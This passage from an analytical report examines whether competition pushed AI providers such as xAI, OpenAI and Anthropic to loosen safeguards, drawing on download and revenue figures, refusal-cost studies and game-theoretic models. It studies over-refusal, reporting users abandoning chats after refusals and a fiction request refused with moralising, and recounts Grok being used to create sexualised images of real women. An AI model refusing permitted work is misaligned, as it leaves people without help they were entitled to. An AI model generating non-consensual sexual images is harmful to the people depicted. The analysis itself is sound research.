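These dates are projections, and AISI cautions against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, the gap was still wide. When CAISI tested models on writing exploits for browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. Chinese developers have also begun to remove cyber functions or withhold weights, which would lengthen the lag.

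The lag may also depend on the restrictions. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, limiting who can use the best American models would also slow the development of models that copy them, and the lag L would grow.

AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures may slightly overstate the lag. Its simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The results cover only cyber tasks and can't be applied to biology.

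A lead of four to seven months is still useful to defenders with access to the restricted models, because they can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. It is short for a hospital or local council that takes a year to replace old software. The length of the lead also matters for OpenAI's competitor clause. If an open-weight model without comparable safeguards catches up with each new generation within months, OpenAI could argue each time that a rival had met the trigger. It would then have to show that loosening its own model added no meaningful risk, even though many people who could never run a 1.56-terabyte model themselves can use ChatGPT.

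## How far competition explains the changes

Competition can push providers to loosen their models only if looser models win customers or the providers believe they do. Grok is the best test case because xAI marketed it as permissive and several analytics companies have estimated its downloads and revenue.

### Grok's growth and its causes

Grok's downloads began to climb on 17 February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3 and offered it free, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025). Ariel's *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* notes that they surged again in April, after xAI made Grok free on X. A new model and free access explain both rises well enough without looser rules.

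xAI's launches in July 2025 allow a cleaner comparison, because it released a better model and a more permissive product within a week. Grok 4 came out on 9 July. By 11 July daily revenue from iPhones had risen from $99,000 to $419,000 and daily downloads from 52,000 to 197,000, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike* (2025). The flirtatious companions followed on 14 July. A day later downloads were up 40%, but revenue had risen only 9%, to $337,000, according to BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads*. Only subscribers paying $30 a month could use the companions, so revenue is the better measure of demand for them, and few people paid straight away. Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go* (2026) claims that downloads and spending jumped sharply after xAI added adult features, but gives no figures.

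The image and video generator, with its "Spicy" mode, seems to have sold better. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) reports that Grok's monthly app revenue, after store fees, rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. It also credits Grok 4, the companions and Musk's constant promotion on X. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue Rose 119% in Q3* gives most weight to image generation, and adds that Google's Gemini app had its best month in September. Google offered no "Spicy" mode, so many of Grok's new customers may just have wanted to make pictures and videos.

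Permissiveness and growth coincided most closely in January 2026, when X users were using Grok to undress women in images. Average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than over the same days in December, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok's app earned a record $17 million that month. Fortune (2026) reported that its share of the chatbot app market had reached 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. But the scandal also publicized Grok, and Ariel notes that January was a strong month for AI apps in general.

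Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to AppMagic figures in Social Media Today. Grok ranked second among chatbot apps by daily users in January but fifth by April, behind Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as well as ChatGPT, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

This looks like strong evidence that customers wanted the looser product and left when xAI tightened it, but X had also put image generation behind a paywall, which would reduce downloads of any app. Grok's downloads in April also appear to have been lower than in December, when they were roughly 12 million if January's were 72% higher. (This is a rough calculation that mixes two companies' estimates.) The new limits may also have driven away customers from before January, or rivals may have improved.

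Few of Grok's users pay. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing reported 117 million monthly Grok users in March 2026 and 1.9 million paying Grok subscribers, or about 1.6%, according to Social Media Today. Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reported that only 0.174% of 260,000 Americans surveyed paid for Grok in the second quarter. Anthropic enforces far more restrictions, yet Claude's app has earned $2.69 per download and Grok's $0.89, by Ariel's estimate. Geography explains part of the gap, since India supplies nearly as many of Grok's downloads as the US but only 2% of its revenue.

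Permissiveness also has costs that don't appear in download charts. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is far more than the roughly $79 million Grok's app earned in its first year, though the reserve also covers other disputes and the app figure excludes subscriptions sold on the web. SpaceX also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok's images. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that this had already happened.

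### Customers who object to new limits

In 2026 Grok's customers complained to the government about its restrictions. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) requested complaints about Grok from the Federal Trade Commission, which had 873 and released 153.

A subscriber in Minnesota wrote in May that Grok was blocking nearly every video request, including pictures and prompts that had worked weeks earlier, and called this a "bait and switch". A New Jersey user who had been writing fiction with Grok since December complained that it now refused to write a kidnapping and lectured them on morality. Someone in Texas wanted to make "completely uncensored" deepfakes. The fiction writer was probably describing over-refusal, but the Texan may have been asking xAI to remove a protection for the people depicted.

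Other customers had the opposite complaint, citing racial bias and a disturbing image of a child that they had not asked for. Many complained about unrelated problems, such as how hard it was to cancel. The Minnesota subscriber also said that xAI had cut the number of videos included in the price. Novak could not verify the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are not a representative sample. The complaints show that some customers will contest a restriction, but not how many left because of one.

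### Claude's gains from refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic gained customers by keeping a restriction. On 28 February 2026, the day after the government cut Anthropic off, Claude became the most downloaded app in the US, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US deletions of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. On 2 March Claude had about 149,000 US downloads and ChatGPT had 124,000, according to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic's Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026).

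Claude had already entered the top ten in Apple's US App Store on 13 February, after a Super Bowl campaign about advertising in ChatGPT, as 9to5Mac noted. The percentages also make ChatGPT's losses look much larger than they were. Its daily US users fell only 2% from the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

The Pentagon dispute is also a poor test of whether people will accept refusals. Anthropic was limiting what the military could do with Claude, so the new customers gave up nothing themselves. They may have been rewarding a company for standing up to the government, and some might leave if Claude refused their own requests.

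### What a refusal costs a provider

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what happens right after a refusal, using logs of real conversations with 15 models. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model says, so simply comparing refused users with answered users would exaggerate the cost. Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in a model's replies. In one pair of conversations, two users sent the model Vicuna-13b the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who carried on. Across many near-identical requests like these, Kireyev estimated:

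cost = share of refused users who sent another message − share who would have done so if the model had answered

The measure covers only conversations in which the model refused. Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and data set. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one model, Koala-13b, the estimated loss was 21 points in the simple comparison and 3 points in the adjusted one.

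The loss was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and shrank to 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 among conversations chosen for their risky content, so a company whose customers rarely ask for anything risky can't estimate its own losses from another company's figures. Users who stay are not necessarily satisfied. In the GPT-3.5 data, 78% of the messages users typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

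Kireyev measured whether people kept talking, not whether they moved to a rival. The logs also come from free research platforms whose users are often enthusiasts. Kireyev cites a study by Stefan Pasch that comes closer to measuring a choice between rivals. Pasch analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and found that replies refusing on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other replies. He did not adjust for the kind of request, so some of that difference may come from what people were asking.

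The wording of a refusal also affects how people react. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with invented answers, but a short explanation raised their average rating of occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found that people reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial help. A provider can therefore win back some annoyed customers without giving them anything dangerous. This makes motives harder to separate, because a company under commercial pressure may make a real correction, as OpenAI arguably did with safe completions.

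### Formal models of the race

Most accounts of a race to loosen rules assume something like a scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing how AI models handle strategic choices. Two invented companies must each decide whether to keep strict safeguards. If we score one company's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the scenario gives:

| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
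| Company stays strict | 3 | 1 |
| Company loosens | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by loosening whatever its rival does, so both loosen and each gets 2, when each would have had 3 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it assumes that high-paying customers move to the looser company. Suppose the scores are money and loosening also costs c in lawsuits, fines and lost business customers. The bottom row becomes 4 − c and 2 − c, and once c is above 1 the company does better by staying strict in both cases. SpaceX's reserve for litigation suggests that c was substantial for sexual images of real people. It is probably much smaller for political opinions.

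Competition can also work in the customer's favour. In one of the settings in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user compares several AI providers and picks the one that serves her best. She does about as well as she would with a single provider whose aims matched hers perfectly. This is a reasonable account of how competition corrects over-refusal, but the guarantee covers only the user. If she wants a nude picture of a colleague, a provider competing to serve her has no reason in this model to protect him.

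Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one provider that sells its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider may spend too little on safety because the firms keep part of the benefit. Competition among the firms pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy assumes that more safety work never makes the model less useful, which leaves out the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The main version also has no rival provider for customers to switch to.

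The most pessimistic result comes from Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. In their model people send AI agents to deal with strangers. A constrained AI can only cooperate, an unconstrained one can also cheat, and each side sees which kind the other has chosen. Two cooperators get R each and two cheats get P each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets T and leaves the cooperator with S, where T > R > P > S. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Cooperative people gain an extra b when both sides cooperate, but without a constrained AI they will cooperate only if they think the chance that the other side will too is at least:

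κ = (P − S) ÷ (R + b − T + P − S)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, then κ is one half, so everybody cheats when less than half the population is cooperative. In that case, the first cooperative person to adopt a constrained AI gets 6 when she meets another cooperative person, who can see that she is bound to cooperate and cooperates in return. She gets 0 when she meets a selfish person. Without the AI she would get 1 from either. Adopting is therefore better for her if 6x > 1, where x is the cooperative share of the population, so that share need only exceed one sixth.

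Selfish people can also see the constraint, and they cheat her and collect 5. Ao and Wu assume that types of people who earn more become more common over time, so the cooperative share falls until nobody wants the constrained AI. In one extension, people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI, and there is then an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the constrained one.

The constraint in this model protects the other party, so it is closer to a floor than an ordinary refusal is. But in the model both AIs are free, no company decides what to sell, and demand falls only because the population's character changes. Such a change could hardly have happened between 2023 and 2026, so the model is a warning about the long run but a poor explanation of the changes so far.

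### What each explanation predicts

A change caused by competition should come soon after a rival's move and affect products that customers can easily leave, which describes consumer chatbots better than systems a hospital has under contract. A correction of over-refusal should reduce false refusals without increasing harmful answers. Changes caused by political pressure should come around January 2025, when the US administration changed, and mostly concern contested opinions.

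These tests are weakest for early 2025. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, and Grok 3 appeared four weeks later, so a change made that spring passes two timing tests. The two-rate test avoids this problem because it does not depend on dates.

### The Model Spec of February 2025

OpenAI published its "intellectual freedom" version of the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, five days before Grok 3 launched, so it can't have been reacting to that launch. OpenAI might have expected the launch, and xAI had been advertising Grok's "spicy" answers since 2023, but few people could switch from ChatGPT to Grok at the time. According to Ariel, xAI had released Grok's iPhone app in only a handful of countries at the end of December, and the Android version arrived in early February. X users could already use Grok, but its big gains in customers came later.

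The plan for adult content is older still. It dates from the May 2024 draft, so neither Grok's later success nor the new administration can explain why OpenAI first considered it. Competition may have led OpenAI to keep considering it.

Over-refusal is harder to test as an explanation because OpenAI did not publish the two rates for this change. If OpenAI mainly wanted to fix how its models handled politics, GPT-4.1's SpeechMap results two months later suggest the fix was slow.

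The timing of the remaining change, on contested opinions, fits political pressure, although OpenAI denies it and had begun to rethink its rules under the previous president. Political pressure probably affected how OpenAI presented the change and perhaps when it published it, but there is no good evidence that it produced the underlying policy. OpenAI's drafts and internal messages from late 2024 would settle much of this, but they are not public.

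### Eight changes compared

The table applies the three tests to eight changes. The confidence ratings are judgements.

| Change | Soon after a rival's move, where users can switch? | Fewer false refusals, no more harm? | Near January 2025, on contested opinions? | Likeliest cause and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | No, it preceded Grok 3 | Rates not published | Yes, for the opinions part | Adult content: OpenAI's earlier plan (medium). Opinions: politics and correction inseparable (low) |
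| OpenAI's rules on images of public figures, March 2025 | Partly, seven months after Grok | Rates not published | Timing fits, subject only partly | Correction, with competition adding urgency (medium) |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | Partly, Meta compared it with Grok | Only the benefit published | Yes | Politics and competition inseparable (low) |
| OpenAI's safe completions, August 2025 | No clear trigger | Yes in ordinary use, disputed for hostile requests | No | Correction (medium) |
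| OpenAI's erotica plan, October 2025 | Yes, three months after Grok's companions | Untested, never launched | No | Competition, for the timing (medium) |
| Anthropic's safety policy, February 2026 | No particular move | Does not apply | No | Fear of losing ground to rivals (medium) |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February 2026 | Yes, within days of xAI | Does not apply | No | Government demand, which rivals made effective (high) |
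| Anthropic's looser filters, November 2026 | No clear trigger | Yes, by Anthropic's account | No | Correction (medium) |

Competition explains the timing of OpenAI's erotica plan better than it explains why OpenAI had the idea. Competition with Grok also does not explain why OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026, two months after Grok's best month ever. If OpenAI had simply been following the download charts, it would have hurried to launch.

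The need to impress investors can push a company to loosen its rules, although some of OpenAI's investors had doubts about erotica. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that companies are loosening image rules to show that their user bases are growing and that people will pay. A company that needs money may loosen its rules before it has lost any customers to a rival, and a test based on customers switching would miss that.

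The causes cannot be separated in Llama 4's case, because competition and political pressure both favored a model that answers more political questions. Meta's comparison with Grok is evidence of competition, and the House Judiciary Committee's letter, sent the month before the release, is evidence of political pressure.

The Pentagon contract fails the political test as stated, because it came 13 months after the inauguration and had nothing to do with chatbots' opinions, but the test is too narrow here. The government was acting as a customer, and its demand for "all lawful uses" was the immediate cause of the change. Competition strengthened the government's position, since Hegseth could tell Amodei that other vendors had raised no such concerns. OpenAI would have had no such terms to accept without the demand, and the Pentagon would have had to bargain harder with Anthropic if no rival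 had been willing. Both causes were necessary, so dividing the responsibility into percentages would make no sense.

Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge to pause, that a careful company would fall behind if it paused alone, fits the text of its new policy much better than government pressure does. The policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei and threatened the company, but two days later Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The policy also deals with catastrophic risks from Anthropic's own models, whereas the contract dispute was about what the military could do with them. The stated reason concerns competition to build the best models, which would exist even if no customer had ever left Claude because of a refusal.
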